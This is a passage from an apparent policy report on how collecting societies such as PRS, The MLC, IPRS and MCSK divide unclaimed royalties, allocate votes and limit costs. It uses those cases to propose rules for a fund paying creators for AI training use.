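Rowntree argued that writers are more likely than publishers to be missing from PRS's records, so more of the unmatched money was theirs. PRS has about 10,000 publisher members, and its staff are more familiar with their names than with writers' names. Publishers also often collect foreign and some online royalties directly, so only the writer's share of that income passes through PRS and can go unmatched there. Dividing unmatched money in the same proportions as matched money would therefore move some of it from writers to publishers.

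PRS estimated that publishers had received about £55 million of unmatched money over the period. An expert for Rowntree thought publishers might have received another £150 million through other organisations. The tribunal accepted for the sake of argument that the total could be around £200 million. The claim was for the share of this that should have gone to writers, but nobody could say how much that was.

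Rowntree did not accuse PRS of searching badly, and he accepted that it needed some rule for dividing the money it couldn't match. When PRS applied to have the case thrown out, it accepted that the court should assume, for that application, that writers lost more than publishers from missing data. No court has decided whether they did.

The tribunal struck out Rowntree's claim in August 2025. It reasoned that PRS might owe the unmatched money to the particular people whose songs had been played but not identified, whereas Rowntree was claiming on behalf of all songwriter members, most of whom had been paid correctly for their own songs. PRS could have given the money to the neediest members, to a charity or to everyone equally, but its choice was not unlawful just because some people might prefer those options.

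The Court of Appeal agreed in June 2026, focusing on the lack of an alternative. Any rule for dividing unmatched money will produce different payments from those based on perfect records, so the judges thought that difference could not make a rule unfair. Rowntree had to compare pro rata distribution with another rule that PRS could use. His lawyers accepted that they needed a comparison but did not offer one.

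They had mentioned equal shares in their written argument, then dropped the idea. Lord Justice Miles explained that it would not have helped, because equal shares would take money from songwriters like Ed Sheeran, whose songs have been played billions of times, and give it to members whose songs are hardly ever played. Many of the songwriters in the claim would have been worse off as a result.

The court also asked why writers and publishers should be the groups that matter. Folk songwriters might have worse data than pop songwriters, and songs from before 2000 worse data than recent ones. If each group could demand its own adjustment, the possible rules would be endless. Miles added that he saw no reason why giving the money to an appropriate charity would have broken competition law. The pro rata rule at least gives members something.

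### How much the judgment settles

The judgment makes it hard to challenge pro rata distribution under British competition law when a society has searched properly and nobody has proposed a workable alternative. Whether the method is fair is a broader question. The court noted that a dominant organisation doesn't have to run its business in the way that best suits its customers, and it decided the case assuming that writers as a group would have received more if the records had been complete.

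Miles went further in one passage and found no plausible basis for suggesting a more accurate distribution, because the necessary information is missing. This is true of individual songs but may not be true of groups such as writers. PRS could pick a few thousand unmatched uses at random and spend whatever it takes to identify as many as possible. If 70% of the money in the sample belonged to writers, PRS could give writers 70% of the remaining unclaimed money. It would still need a way to divide that 70% among them, and some uses in the sample would remain unidentified.

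Rowntree's lawyers suggested sampling. The court replied that this would only prove what it was already assuming, that writers lose more, and would not produce a rule. That seems a little strict, since a measured split could almost serve as a rule, but the lawyers never proposed using it as one. Splitting money between classes is workable. For home-recording royalties, another section of the U.S. Code gives half of the musical works fund to publishers and half to writers.

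The objection about folk songs is harder to answer, because a society could divide its members in many ways. It could group them by whatever best predicts missing data, which might be low earnings or the lack of a publisher rather than being a writer.

### What the case cost

Rowntree's side estimated its legal costs at a little under £18 million if the case went ahead. The company funding the case might have received as much as the songwriters, or more. The tribunal remarked that the class was "in a manner of speaking, suing itself", because PRS has no shareholders and any damages would have come out of its members' royalties.

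PRS spent just under £2.6 million defending itself before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In the tribunal's *Ruling (Costs)* (2026), the chair, Justin Turner, found this far too much for a case that was neither legally nor factually complicated. He awarded PRS £750,000 plus VAT, which Rowntree's insurance covered in full, according to the tribunal's *Reasoned Order* (2026). PRS had to cover the remaining £1.8 million or so, a little over £10 for each of its 175,000 members, not counting the costs of the appeal.

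In March 2023, PRS offered Rowntree's lawyers a meeting with members of its council and said it would consider specific proposals for changing its distribution policy. The lawyers didn't take up the offer. Turner thought Rowntree should have accepted and consulted more widely and that PRS could also have done more, but that meetings would probably not have changed the outcome.

After the appeal, Rowntree said he accepted that competition law could not deal with the complaint and that he would welcome working with PRS to reduce unmatched money, according to Complete Music Update. The tribunal had suggested that songwriters take such complaints to PRS's own committees. That would be much cheaper than litigation, but a committee with equal numbers of writers and publishers may not readily agree to take money from publishers, and its successful writers may also gain from the pro rata rule.

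### The European timetable

EU law regulates the search for rightsholders more closely than the final division of unclaimed money. Article 13 of Directive 2014/26, the EU's main law on collecting societies, requires a society to pay rightsholders within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money. It may take longer for objective reasons, such as late reports from users or difficulty in matching works to owners. If the society can't identify or find a rightsholder, it must keep their money separate in its accounts.

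The society must also take all necessary measures to find the people owed the money. Within three months of the payment deadline, it must give its members and partner societies a list of the works concerned, including any titles and names it has. It must check its own membership records and other readily available records. If that fails, it must publish the list within another year.

Three years after the end of the financial year, the society may treat the money as non-distributable, provided it has made the required search. Its members then decide in a general assembly how to use the money. A member state can restrict their choice, for instance to social, cultural and educational activities that benefit rightsholders. A rightsholder who comes forward late can still claim the money for as long as national law allows.

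A society whose financial year is the calendar year, and which took the full time allowed at each stage, would pay out money collected in 2026 by the end of September 2027, inform its members by the end of that year and publish the list by the end of 2028. The money would become non-distributable at the end of 2029, so the public would have only one year to find their names on the list. One year looks too short, because the MLC was still finding owners for a good deal of money after three years.

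The assembly that votes on the unclaimed money is also biased, because most of the people who lost the money won't be there and many of those voting will gain from pro rata distribution. A member state can reduce this problem by limiting the money to cultural or social uses, though the missing owners still get nothing unless they come forward.

PRS's rules include the same three-year period and the term "non-distributable". In practice, such a hold protects people whose song the society has identified. If a society immediately divides the money for unidentified songs, as PRS does in broadcasting, it has none of that money left to hold.

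### Rules for an AI fund

An AI fund that pays creators should keep separate accounts for works it can't identify, owners it can't identify and known owners it can't reach. If it can't reach a known owner, it should hold the money in that person's name for as long as the law allows a claim, rather than share it among other recipients, and should let heirs collect it.

The fund should publish its list of unmatched works straight after the first round of payments, rather than up to two years later. AI developers may object that the list would reveal what they used for training. If legislators accept that objection, the fund could offer a search page where authors look up their own names and titles, as long as it also publishes the total it is holding. But a search page helps only people who already suspect that the fund owes them money.

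How long a fund holds unclaimed money should depend partly on results. Five years would be a reasonable minimum for a new fund with no catalogue, given the Copyright Office's advice and the rise in The MLC's match rates. After that, the fund could keep searching as long as another year's search finds owners for clearly more money than the search costs. Somebody who gains nothing from the leftovers, such as an outside regulator, should decide when to stop. The search should also have a final date, because the fund's managers could otherwise prolong it indefinitely to keep their jobs.

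The fund could then divide the remaining money according to its late matches. If 60% of the money it matched after the first year went to authors who had previously received less than £100, it would give that group 60% of the remaining money. The people it never finds may differ from those it finds late, but they probably have more in common with them than with the people it paid at once. If there are too few late matches to be useful, the fund could carefully study a random sample instead.

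Even if the fund paid a flat amount for each work, distributing unclaimed money pro rata would favour recipients with many works. Every identified work would get the same extra amount, so a publisher with 10,000 titles would get 10,000 times as much as an author with one. The fund should cap how much unclaimed money any one recipient can receive. It could hold back about a quarter of this money for late claims, as PRS does for its smaller online services, and pay any further claims from current income.

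Developers shouldn't get unclaimed money back unless they overpaid by mistake. A refund would reward a developer for keeping poor records of its training data. If the fund charges developers extra for incomplete records, it could spend that surcharge on searching for the people it owes.

Unclaimed money is simpler to handle in a fund that pays equal dividends, because the fund knows how much each person is due. It could hold a missed payment for several years and, if it is still unclaimed, add it to the next dividend. In a fund that pays countries, money might go unclaimed because a state is at war or under sanctions. The fund should keep that money for the country's people, since dividing it among the other members would give their governments a reason to keep the country out.

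## Allocating votes and board seats

A longer search for missing owners, or a cap on leftover payments, would cost successful members money, so a fund is unlikely to adopt such rules if those members control the vote. This would be capture, in which a subgroup controls an organisation's decisions and uses that control for its own benefit. Capture can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because a society's constitution may already give its largest members enough votes.

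### How large members gain control

The most direct way to allocate votes is to give members one for every pound they earn. Large members can reasonably argue for this, because decisions about the money affect them most and a blanket licence would be worth much less if they took their catalogues elsewhere. But this system also lets them decide how to divide everyone else's income.

Membership tiers are a milder version. PRS has four, according to PRS for Music's *Memorandum and Articles of Association* (2024). Standard members have no vote in elections to its board, the Members' Council. A Voting member gives one vote to each candidate they choose, a Voting Plus member gives five, and a Principal Voting member gives ten or twenty, according to PRS for Music's *Vote* (2026). Only Principal Voting members may stand, according to PRS for Music's *Influence the future of PRS*, so Voting and Voting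 Plus members cannot elect anyone from their own tiers.

Some seats are filled without a ballot. In May 2026 Ross Greening, an executive vice-president at Universal Music Publishing, joined the PRS council as a "Designated Publisher Council Member" (PRS for Music, 2026). PRS had no publisher vacancies to fill by election that year. When a seat is reserved for a big company, smaller publishers can't vote that company off the board. Reserved seats can also protect weak groups, which would often lose an open election.

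Low turnout helps whoever has the most at stake. In PRS's 2026 ballot for three writer seats, the seven candidates received a total of 28,979 weighted votes, according to Civica Election Services' *Report of Voting* (2026). The published result doesn't give the number of voters, but it could be as low as about 480, if every voter gave 20 votes to each of three candidates, or as high as nearly 29,000, less than 18% of PRS's writer members, if every voter gave one vote to one candidate.

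Large members may also dominate the technical committees. Writers and publishers have equal numbers on the PRS committee that reviews the formula, and its members must act in the interests of all PRS members, as the Court of Appeal noted. But a big publisher can send someone who works on royalties full-time and has colleagues to test a proposed formula on its catalogue, while a songwriter has to read the committee's papers between jobs. When a proposal contains 60 pages of weights, the better-prepared side will probably get its way more often.

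### A vote among 1,000 members

Suppose a society has 1,000 members and £1,000,000 to divide. Ten large members earn 60% of it, or £60,000 each. The other 990 share £400,000, about £404 each.

The large members propose new weights that would move £40,000 from the 990 small members to the ten large ones. Each large member would gain £4,000 and each small one would lose about £40. Some small members propose instead to pay everybody £1,000, which would cost each large member £59,000. Everyone who votes follows their own interest, and the ten large members always vote.

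| Voting rule | The ten's share of all votes | £40,000 to the ten, everyone votes | £40,000 to the ten, 10% of small members vote | Equal payments, everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per £1 earned | 60% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| One member, one vote | 1% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| One vote per £400 earned, up to 20 | 17% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Separate majorities of large and small members | A veto for each group | Fails | Fails | Fails |

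Suppose a society allocates votes by earnings, and its ten large members have 60,000 votes each while its 990 small members share 400,000 equally. The large members win by 600,000 votes to 400,000 even if every small member votes. If only 99 small members vote, they have 40,000 votes between them, fewer than a single large member.

One member, one vote creates the opposite danger. The 990 can vote themselves equal payments, and the ten may leave in response. Few radio stations would then want a licence covering only the remaining 990.

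The cap seems a fair compromise only when enough small members vote. The ten have 200 votes between them, so just over a fifth of the small members must vote against them to win. If only 10% of the small members vote, the ten win by 200 to 99. A fund that uses capped votes should therefore work out the result at its actual turnout, because the 17% in the table applies only if everyone votes.

Requiring a separate majority from each group blocks both proposals, because each takes money from a group that can vote it down. It also makes reform difficult, since six of the ten large members could stop a change that the other 994 people wanted. The rule suits decisions about how to divide money, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it suits decisions such as choosing a software supplier poorly.

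The result also depends on how the society defines its groups. Suppose it requires separate majorities of writers and publishers but counts votes by earnings within each group. The highest-earning writers and publishers could then agree on a formula that hurts the lower-earning members of both groups.

### Equal seats at PRS

PRS's Members' Council has ten writers, ten publishers, four independent members and the chief executive. If all 25 vote, a majority is 13, so writers and publishers each need three votes from outside their own group. PRS for Music's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* also states that independent members chair every committee, and writers and publishers take turns chairing the council.

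Crispin Hunt, the council's president, told PRS for Music (2026) that PRS is one of the few places in the industry where creators "control the purse strings". Creators have 40% of the seats, so they share control at best, though they still have far more say than most songwriters have over a record company or a streaming service.

The publisher and writer directors on the council have very different amounts at stake. In 2025 PRS paid £147.9 million in royalties to its directors and to people and companies connected with them, about 14% of everything it paid out. Publisher directors and their connections received £145.4 million, and writer directors and theirs received £2.6 million. The publishers' figure is mostly company income rather than personal earnings, and PRS calculated it by the same rules as everyone else's. Still, one weight in the formula could be worth millions to a publisher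 director's employer.

The writer directors aren't typical either. The £2.6 million paid to them and their connected parties averages about £256,000 for each of the ten directors, while PRS's total payments average roughly £6,000 per member. A council of successful songwriters may defend writers well against publishers and still see little wrong with a rule that favours hits.

PRS's elections do have some effect. In 2026 the singer V V Brown, who had been on the council the year before, came fifth and lost the seat. The winner was Dobs Vye, a television composer whose manifesto opposed "publisher overreach" into writers' share of income. Larger companies don't always get more votes in the publishers' ballot. In 2025 Warner Chappell, one of the three major publishers, took the last of four seats with 1,373 votes, behind candidates from Novello, Faber Music and Concord, according to Civica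 Election Services' *Report of Voting* (2025). If publishers' voting power had increased with their earnings without a limit, Warner Chappell would probably have come first.

### A publisher majority at The MLC

Publishers on the MLC's board can outvote songwriters whenever they agree among themselves. The Music Modernization Act gives the board 14 voting members. Ten represent music publishers, and four are professional songwriters who still own and manage the rights to songs they wrote. Trade associations for publishers, songwriters and streaming services each have a nonvoting seat.

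A separate committee of five copyright owners' representatives and five professional songwriters oversees unclaimed royalties. It drafts the policies for distributing this money, but the board has to approve them. The songwriters on the committee can block a policy if they vote together, but they can't adopt one that the publishers on the board oppose.

Billboard reported that songwriters' groups saw "inherent dangers of conflicts of interest" on The MLC's board. The publishers who gain most when The MLC pays out unclaimed royalties by market share also help decide how hard and how long it first searches for the owners.

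There is a decent case for giving publishers many of the seats. They often own the copyrights that The MLC licenses. They also register songs in large numbers, correct disputed shares and deal with streaming services' data every day, which is most of what The MLC does. A new organisation with a poor catalogue needs people who have built good ones. But this expertise is a better reason to put publishers on the committees that design databases than to give them ten of the 14 votes on leftover money, because they can gain when songs go unmatched.

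The board's record is better than the critics feared. Congress chose market share as the final rule, so even a board made up entirely of songwriters would have to follow it. The board could influence the timing, and The MLC plans to wait well beyond the legal minimum. According to The MLC, the Register of Copyrights let it continue in its role in June 2026, after its first periodic review. The board will be tested most when it has to choose between paying for another search and paying its own members' companies.

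### The case over stadium concerts

Large members can also get better terms by threatening to leave. In June 2024 Robert Fripp of King Crimson, Jim and William Reid of the Jesus and Mary Chain, and other songwriters sued PRS in the High Court. Pace Rights Management, which licenses concerts directly on songwriters' behalf, joined the suit. Pace would gain business if more writers left PRS's blanket licence for live music.

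The claimants' main complaint is that PRS makes leaving too hard. Complete Music Update's *PRS sued over “unreasonable and unnecessary hurdles”* (2024) reports that they also object to its Major Live Concert Service, which charges less for shows at venues that hold more than 5,000 people. They say that acts in the scheme pay an average fee of 0.2% and other members pay 23%, so the rest subsidise successful writers.

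The percentages exaggerate the difference in cash. Under the terms in MusicRadar's *The smaller PRS members are subsidising the larger members*, royalties for most acts come to 4.2% of ticket sales. PRS deducts 23% of those royalties, up to a limit of £1,250 a show, while an act in the scheme pays a flat £125. Three invented shows illustrate the effect:

| Show | Ticket sales | Royalties | PRS's fee | Fee as a share of royalties |
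|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club | £5,000 | £210 | £48 | 23% |
| Large theatre | £100,000 | £4,200 | £966 | 23% |
| Stadium | £1,500,000 | £63,000 | £125 | 0.2% |

If each show cost PRS £100 to process, the stadium act would cover its costs and the club act would cover less than half of its own. The theatre act would pay for the club's shortfall and a good deal more. So the claim that smaller members subsidise larger ones seems most plausible for acts in the middle, though this depends on what each kind of show actually costs to process.

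PRS replied that large shows "tend to be administered efficiently by professional rightholders, managers and venues", according to Complete Music Update's *PRS thinks managers and venues are “inefficient” and “unprofessional”* (2024). The claimants called this an insult to everyone who runs a smaller venue well. PRS may also offer the discount to keep acts that play stadiums, which are the most likely to license their concerts directly.

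A second allegation is harder to explain by cost. The claimants say that PRS's documents show it allotted £1.45 million of the £2.7 million in unclaimed live royalties for 2019 to concerts in the scheme. PRS deals closely with these concerts and should know who played what, so very little of the unclaimed money should come from them.

The two sides also disagree about whether members consented. The claimants say PRS introduced the scheme and the obstacles to leaving without consulting members. PRS says its board and council reviewed its rules on withdrawing live rights, and that members approved them at an annual general meeting. That vote is weaker evidence of consent if the members who benefit most have up to 20 times as many votes as others.

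PRS denies all the allegations and was still fighting the case in November 2024. There seems to have been no ruling or settlement since. In its 2025 accounts, PRS set money aside for disputes over live music and cinemas, without naming this one. Bloomberg Law's *Elton John, Paul McCartney Seek Review of Royalty Payment System* (2025) reports that 18 songwriters, including John and McCartney, wrote to PRS in autumn 2025 to question its costs. Evidently even some of the most successful writers don't feel they run the society.

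### India's reform of IPRS

The Indian Performing Right Society (IPRS) represents songwriters, composers and music publishers. Most popular songs in India come from films. Film producers usually commissioned the songs, took over the writers' rights and passed those rights to music companies, which joined IPRS as rights owners. By the 2000s these companies dominated the society, and many writers complained that they received little or nothing from it.

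Parliament intervened with the Copyright (Amendment) Act 2012. A society's governing body must now have equal numbers of authors and owners, elected from among the members. All members have equal membership rights, and a society may not discriminate between authors and owners when it distributes royalties. Existing societies, including IPRS, had to register again under the new rules, which IPRS did not complete until November 2017. The lyricist Javed Akhtar, who had argued for the reform as a member of parliament's upper house, became chairman of IPRS.

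The same Act limited what writers could sign away. A songwriter can still assign the copyright in a film song, but keeps a right to an equal share of the royalties, except those from showing the film in cinemas. The writer can transfer that right only to heirs or to a collecting society. Without this change, equal seats might have achieved very little, because writers could have held half the seats on the IPRS board while their contracts still gave all the royalties to the companies holding the other half.

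### What European law requires

Articles 6 to 10 of Directive 2014/26 set minimum standards for how societies in the European Union govern themselves. Under Article 6, a society must admit members by objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria, and explain any refusal. Different categories of members must have "fair and balanced" representation in its decisions. Article 7 gives weaker rights to non-members whom the society pays. They get no vote, but they can communicate with the society electronically, ask for information and complain.

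Article 8 requires a general assembly at least once a year. The members appoint and dismiss directors, approve their pay and decide the general policies on distribution, deductions, investment and unclaimed money. Every member has a right to attend and vote, but a country may let societies restrict that right according to how long someone has been a member or how much money they receive. Any restriction must be fair and proportionate. A member may also appoint a proxy if this creates no conflict of interest. A songwriter who appoints a publisher might create one, because the two belong to different categories. Countries can allow an assembly of delegates to replace the full meeting if members elect the delegates at least every four years.

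Article 9 requires a supervisory body, again with fair and balanced representation, that continuously monitors the managers and reports to the members at least once a year. Article 10 requires managers to run the society prudently and to have procedures for avoiding conflicts of interest. Managers and supervisors must declare each year any conflicts and what they received from the society, including royalties.

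These rules allow large members to hold a lot of power. The directive permits votes weighted by earnings if they are proportionate, and it sets no maximum weight. It also doesn't define "fair and balanced".

PPL shows how loosely the directive's wording can be interpreted. Record companies set up this British society for recordings, which also pays performers. Aguilar (2019), in *The collective management of performers' rights in the UK*, found that performers could not vote at its annual general meeting because only owners of recordings were members. Performers had a separate annual meeting instead. After the directive, performers held six of the 16 board seats in 2018, the same number as the record companies, up from four of 17 in 2006. Despite this gain, the record companies kept the right to change PPL's constitution.

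Aguilar also points to a division among performers. Famous artists negotiate royalties with record companies and often share the companies' interests. Session musicians usually get a single fee for the recording, plus whatever PPL pays them. If famous artists take all the performers' seats, session musicians still have nobody in their position on the board.

### Who would be the large members of an AI fund

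An AI company that pays into a fund would have power even without a vote, because it would control the usage data and could threaten to stop its voluntary payments. With a vote, it could also help decide its own fees and how closely its records are audited. The MLC's founding law offers a sensible model. It gives streaming services a nonvoting seat on the board and equal representation with copyright owners on an operations committee, where their technical knowledge is useful. An AI fund could likewise put developers on a data committee and keep them out of decisions about rates, audits and distribution.

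In a fund for creators, the large members would be publishers, record companies and news groups with hundreds of thousands of works. They could also license their archives directly to developers, as stadium acts can license their own concerts. A cap on votes would limit their formal power, but it has to apply to whole corporate groups. Otherwise a company with 30 subsidiaries could register each one as a member and hold 30 times the maximum number of votes. The American law similarly bars companies under common ownership from holding two publisher seats on The MLC's board.

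A fund for creators would probably do best to require separate majorities for changes to the formula, perhaps one among companies and one among individual creators, with one vote for each creator. It should also require a majority among creators who received less than the median payment, so that bestselling authors can't decide for everyone. The fund could set a minimum turnout to prevent a handful of voters from deciding for thousands, but opponents could then defeat a proposal by not voting. When turnout is low, it might be safer to hold a second vote than to reject the proposal.

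In an equal-dividend fund, the powerful member is the government of the day. Alaska's governor appoints all six trustees of the Permanent Fund, two of them from the cabinet, though the legislature and governor set the dividend. Long, staggered terms would stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once, but it could still change the law.

A fund that pays countries could draw on existing models at both extremes of vote allocation. The International Monetary Fund bases votes mainly on countries' economic size. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs 85%. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives ten board votes to donors and ten to developing countries and non-governmental organisations. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. An AI fund could copy this voting rule, but donors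 could still use their veto to keep payments small, and recipients could not force them to contribute more.

### Elected, appointed or chosen by lot

However a fund distributes its seats, someone has to choose the people who represent ordinary recipients.

*Elections* let recipients remove a representative, as PRS's writers did in 2026, but they tend to favour well-known people with time to campaign. A fund with millions of recipients, most of whom receive small sums, would probably have even lower turnout than PRS, so a publisher or union with a good mailing list could decide the result.

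*Appointment* can bring in people with useful skills and no money at stake, such as PRS's independent members. But appointees may depend on whoever appoints them. PPL's performers have three appointed "guardians" as a safeguard, and nobody had ever called on them by the time Aguilar did the research. PPL's chairman took this as proof of good relations, but it could equally mean that the guardians were of little use.

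The best comparison of the two methods comes from American public pension funds. A 2018 study by Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh examined how the make-up of pension boards related to returns on private equity. Boards with many state officials did worse, even though the officials had relatively good financial backgrounds, and part of the reason seemed to be politically convenient investments. Boards dominated by representatives elected by pension members also did worse, but by less, and mainly because they had less financial experience. Training might fix a lack of experience, but not politically motivated investing. Because the study covers investing money rather than dividing it, it offers little evidence on who would write a fairer formula.

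*Random selection* produces a panel that resembles the recipients. In the society with 1,000 members, a randomly chosen panel of 12 would have an 89% chance of containing none of the ten large earners. Nobody can campaign for a place or buy influence over a member before the draw. A 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collected nearly 300 examples of randomly selected citizens' panels, which show that ordinary people can work through difficult material when they have time and balanced advice. But most of these panels advised on one question and then disbanded, and hardly any evidence exists on random panels that run an institution for years. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline.

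An AI fund could use different methods for different jobs. Independent appointees could oversee investments and audits, and elected representatives could hold the recipients' seats on the board. Before the board voted on a change to the formula, a paid panel of randomly chosen recipients could spend a few days studying the figures and publish its view. If the panel objected, the board would need a two-thirds majority to go ahead. The panel might cost tens of thousands of pounds each time, which would be reasonable for a fund that distributes hundreds of millions but wasteful for one that distributes £1 million.

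## Limiting administrative costs and deductions

Panels, audits and searches for missing owners cost money, and at most collecting societies the recipients pay for them out of the pool. Members who wonder whether they are paying too much usually look at the cost ratio, which is the society's administrative costs as a percentage of the money it handles. Societies calculate this ratio in different ways, and a low one isn't always a good sign.

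### Five figures from one society

ALCS's *Annual Transparency Report* for 2024/25 puts its costs at 12.7% of the money it collected for writers. The same accounts support four other figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12.7% | Running costs ÷ money collected during the year |
| About 12% | Running costs ÷ everything paid out during the year, including money from earlier years |
| About 20% | Running costs ÷ payments from that year's collections alone |
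| 10% | Commission deducted from each payment |
| 6% | Commission after ALCS returned a surplus of £1.88 million to members |

ALCS's 6% commission is so low mainly because ALCS invests members' money before paying it out and uses the returns to cover part of its costs. Members still bear those costs, as interest they don't receive. ALCS invests unclaimed money for the same purpose. A society that paid members slowly could therefore charge a lower commission and look cheaper than one that paid promptly.

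Subtracting payments from collections is no better a way to measure costs. PRS paid out 14% less than it collected in 2025, but some of that gap may be money it will pay later. The same subtraction for ALCS gives costs of minus 5%, because it paid out more than it collected.

Other organisations may also take a share before the money arrives. When a British school photocopies a book, the fee goes first to the Copyright Licensing Agency, which deducted 11.6% in 2024/25. Of £100 meant for a writer, £88.40 reaches ALCS, whose commission leaves the writer £79.56 at the 10% rate or £83.10 at the 6% rate. Together, the two deductions take 17% to 20%, although neither organisation charges more than 12%. The Educational Recording Agency, which licenses schools to record broadcasts, deducted only 3.1%, though that may reflect a simpler licence rather than better management.

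A society's accounts leave out the time its members and licensees spend on administration. Towse points out that members do most of the work of registering their songs and books, which can take hours even for someone with a small catalogue. Licensees also spend time reporting what they used. A society could therefore improve its cost ratio by shifting work to members, for example by closing its helpline and giving them a longer form.

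The share of income spent on administration also depends on the fund's size. A £2 million database costs 20% of a £10 million pool but only 1% of a £200 million pool, so a small new fund will look expensive even if its managers are careful.

### When cheap administration costs members more

Suppose two societies each collect £100. The first spends £8 on administration and pays 80% of the rest to the right people. The second spends £14 and pays 97% of the rest to the right people. The first delivers £73.60 correctly and the second £83.42, so members who compared only the cost ratios would choose the wrong society.

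A fund should therefore publish its costs next to the share of payments found correct in a random recheck. It should also separate spending on matching from that on offices and management. ALCS paid outside suppliers about £108,000 for data in 2024/25, roughly 2% of its administrative costs. Its own staff presumably do much more of this work, but the overall cost ratio doesn't show how much.

High pay is easier to recognise. ALCS's chief executive received £248,191 in salary and benefits. According to Band and Butler, the chief executive of AEPI, the Greek music society, had a salary of €625,000. An audit found that AEPI had lost €11.3 million between 2011 and 2014.

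### Kenya's 30% limit

In August 2015 Kenya's copyright regulator, the Kenya Copyright Board, accused the Music Copyright Society of Kenya (MCSK) of passing on only 30% of its revenue to artists. Under the regulator's guideline, at least 70% was supposed to go to artists and no more than 30% to expenses.

Techdirt's *Kenyan Copyright Collection Society Shockingly Found To Be Paying Artists Very Little* quotes a news report with more exact figures. MCSK had spent 58.9% on expenses, left 29.2% for royalties and used 21.9% for "other activities". These add up to 110%, so the last figure may be a misprint for 11.9%, which would bring the total to 100%. The regulator also complained that royalties were falling and that MCSK had ignored requests for a breakdown of its expenses.

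MCSK officials blamed broadcasters in *Kenyan Musicians Escalate Fight For Royalties* (Nzwili, 2016), saying that most stations paid only the minimum fee, $720 a month for radio and $240 for national television, instead of a percentage of their advertising income. They also admitted problems monitoring airplay. The band Elani had received $310 for 2014, its most successful year. After its members complained publicly and collected logs from radio stations themselves, MCSK paid the band another $3,000.

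MCSK's defence has some merit. It collected about $3.8 million a year for some 11,000 members, or $345 each before costs. Meeting the 70% target would have raised the average payment from about $100 to $242, and most members would still have been disappointed. However, low income doesn't explain why a society would spend twice as much on itself as on its members. If broadcasters won't pay, a society has to employ fewer people, but MCSK had over 200 employees in 2017.

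By then a court had frozen MCSK's bank accounts during a criminal investigation, and its chief executive had resigned. The regulator refused to renew MCSK's licence for 2017, partly because the society had not supplied audited accounts on time. The regulator also objected to board expenses above a limit of 8 million shillings, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Juma & 4 others v Kenya Copyright Board & 2 others* (2018). MCSK admitted that the accounts were late and blamed lawsuits by its members.

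The regulator instead licensed a rival, the Music Publishers Association of Kenya. Courts then issued conflicting orders about whether MCSK could keep collecting. In July 2018 three High Court judges declared the rival's licence void because the regulator had not consulted the public before granting it. They also ordered MCSK to account within 30 days for everything it had collected since its own licence expired. The rival's licence had already run out by then, so the ruling had little practical effect.

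In 2019 the regulator had MCSK and two other music societies send joint invoices and pay the income into a supervised account. For April to June they paid out 80 million of the 118 million shillings they collected, or 68%. MCSK alone had paid out 13% the year before, according to Nation's *From the horse’s mouth*, an opinion piece that praised the regulator's measures.

The societies came close to the 70% target in a quarter when MCSK paid members the same amount however often stations had played their music. About 14,000 members each received 2,530 shillings, roughly $24, by mobile money, as Music In Africa's *Kenyan CMOs under fire over royalty payments* (2019) reports. Many members were furious, but a flat payment is cheap to administer because nobody has to match plays to members.

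The dispute resumed in February 2024, when the regulator announced that MCSK had collected 139 million shillings in 2023 and paid out 9.6 million, or 7%, according to Music In Africa's *Kenyan artists paid less than 10% of royalties in 2023*. MCSK's new chief executive, Ezekiel Mutua, replied that it was still paying out the 2023 money and would finish in late March. He also asked which Kenyan law contained a 70% rule, as The Star's *Mutua claps back as KECOBO questions royalty payout* (2024) reports. KAMP, the record producers' society, said the regulator had overlooked some of its documents and that KAMP's own figure was 41%.

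Mutua was right that payments made by December don't measure a society's costs. But the regulator said that the societies had set aside none of the money they collected after March 2023 for royalties. If so, waiting a few months would not have solved the problem.

### MCSK loses its licence again

In April 2025, after another High Court ruling, the regulator gave MCSK a six-month provisional licence. On 14 October it refused to renew the licence. According to Pulse's *Inside row between MCSK & KECOBO* (2026), MCSK had not supplied audited accounts for the previous five years or proved that its costs were below 30%. MCSK appealed, but the Copyright Tribunal lifted an order that had let it continue collecting. In December a High Court judge declined to suspend the Tribunal's decision and set a hearing for July 2026. In February 2026 the High Court confirmed that MCSK could not charge anyone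 without a licence, which left its roughly 16,000 members without a working society of their own.

KAMP had kept its licence, but in July 2026 the regulator suspended it for three months after allegations of financial mismanagement. KAMP protested. A third society, PAVRISK, now has to collect KAMP's royalties and keep them in a separate account until the regulator decides what to do with them, according to Capital FM's *PAVRISK takes over KAMP royalty collections after suspension* (2026). The government also moved royalty collection and distribution to eCitizen, its online services platform, as Omelo reported in *Government moves copyright royalties to eCitizen platform*. In August the regulator dissolved KAMP's board.

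A 30% limit is generous compared with Towse's range of around 8% to 20% for British societies. The limit failed in Kenya because the two sides disagreed about whether it was law and what counted towards it, and because the regulator often had no audited accounts to check. The regulator's main penalty, refusing a licence, also cut off the artists it was meant to protect.

The law establishing an AI fund should state the cost limit, count partners' deductions as costs, and average costs over three years so that a late payment doesn't look like waste. If the fund exceeded the limit, freezing managers' pay would hurt recipients less than closing the fund. New funds would need a higher limit for a few years while they built their databases.

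### Deductions for culture, welfare and advocacy

Many societies also spend members' money on prizes, hardship grants and political campaigns. ALCS gave £192,295 to such causes in 2024/25, about 0.4% of what it collected, including money for a prize for disabled poets and a Society of Authors fund for writers in difficulty. It presumably paid for its campaign for laws that would make AI developers disclose their training data from its ordinary operating budget.

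The case for small deductions of this kind is fairly strong. A writer with £40 to collect can't lobby a government, and a writer who pays for a campaign alone is paying for something that benefits everyone else too. Hardship grants work as a kind of insurance in a profession with irregular incomes. A prize can help writers whose work is too new to earn much from photocopying.

Deductions for grants and campaigns come out of every member's royalties, but few members benefit directly. Managers may favour causes that bring them invitations and good publicity, and people on a grant committee can reward their friends. Members may also disagree with a campaign. For example, a novelist who uses AI tools to draft books might not want to fund a campaign for stricter AI rules, but has no other society to join.

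### The Copyright Agency's campaign fund

Australia's Copyright Agency built up a much larger advocacy fund, worth A$15.5 million. Band and Butler, drawing on a 2017 newspaper report, write that the agency had been setting this money aside since 2013 without disclosing it in its annual reports. The money came from fees that schools and universities had paid for works whose owners the agency could not trace. The agency used the fund to oppose American-style fair use, which allows some copying without permission or payment.

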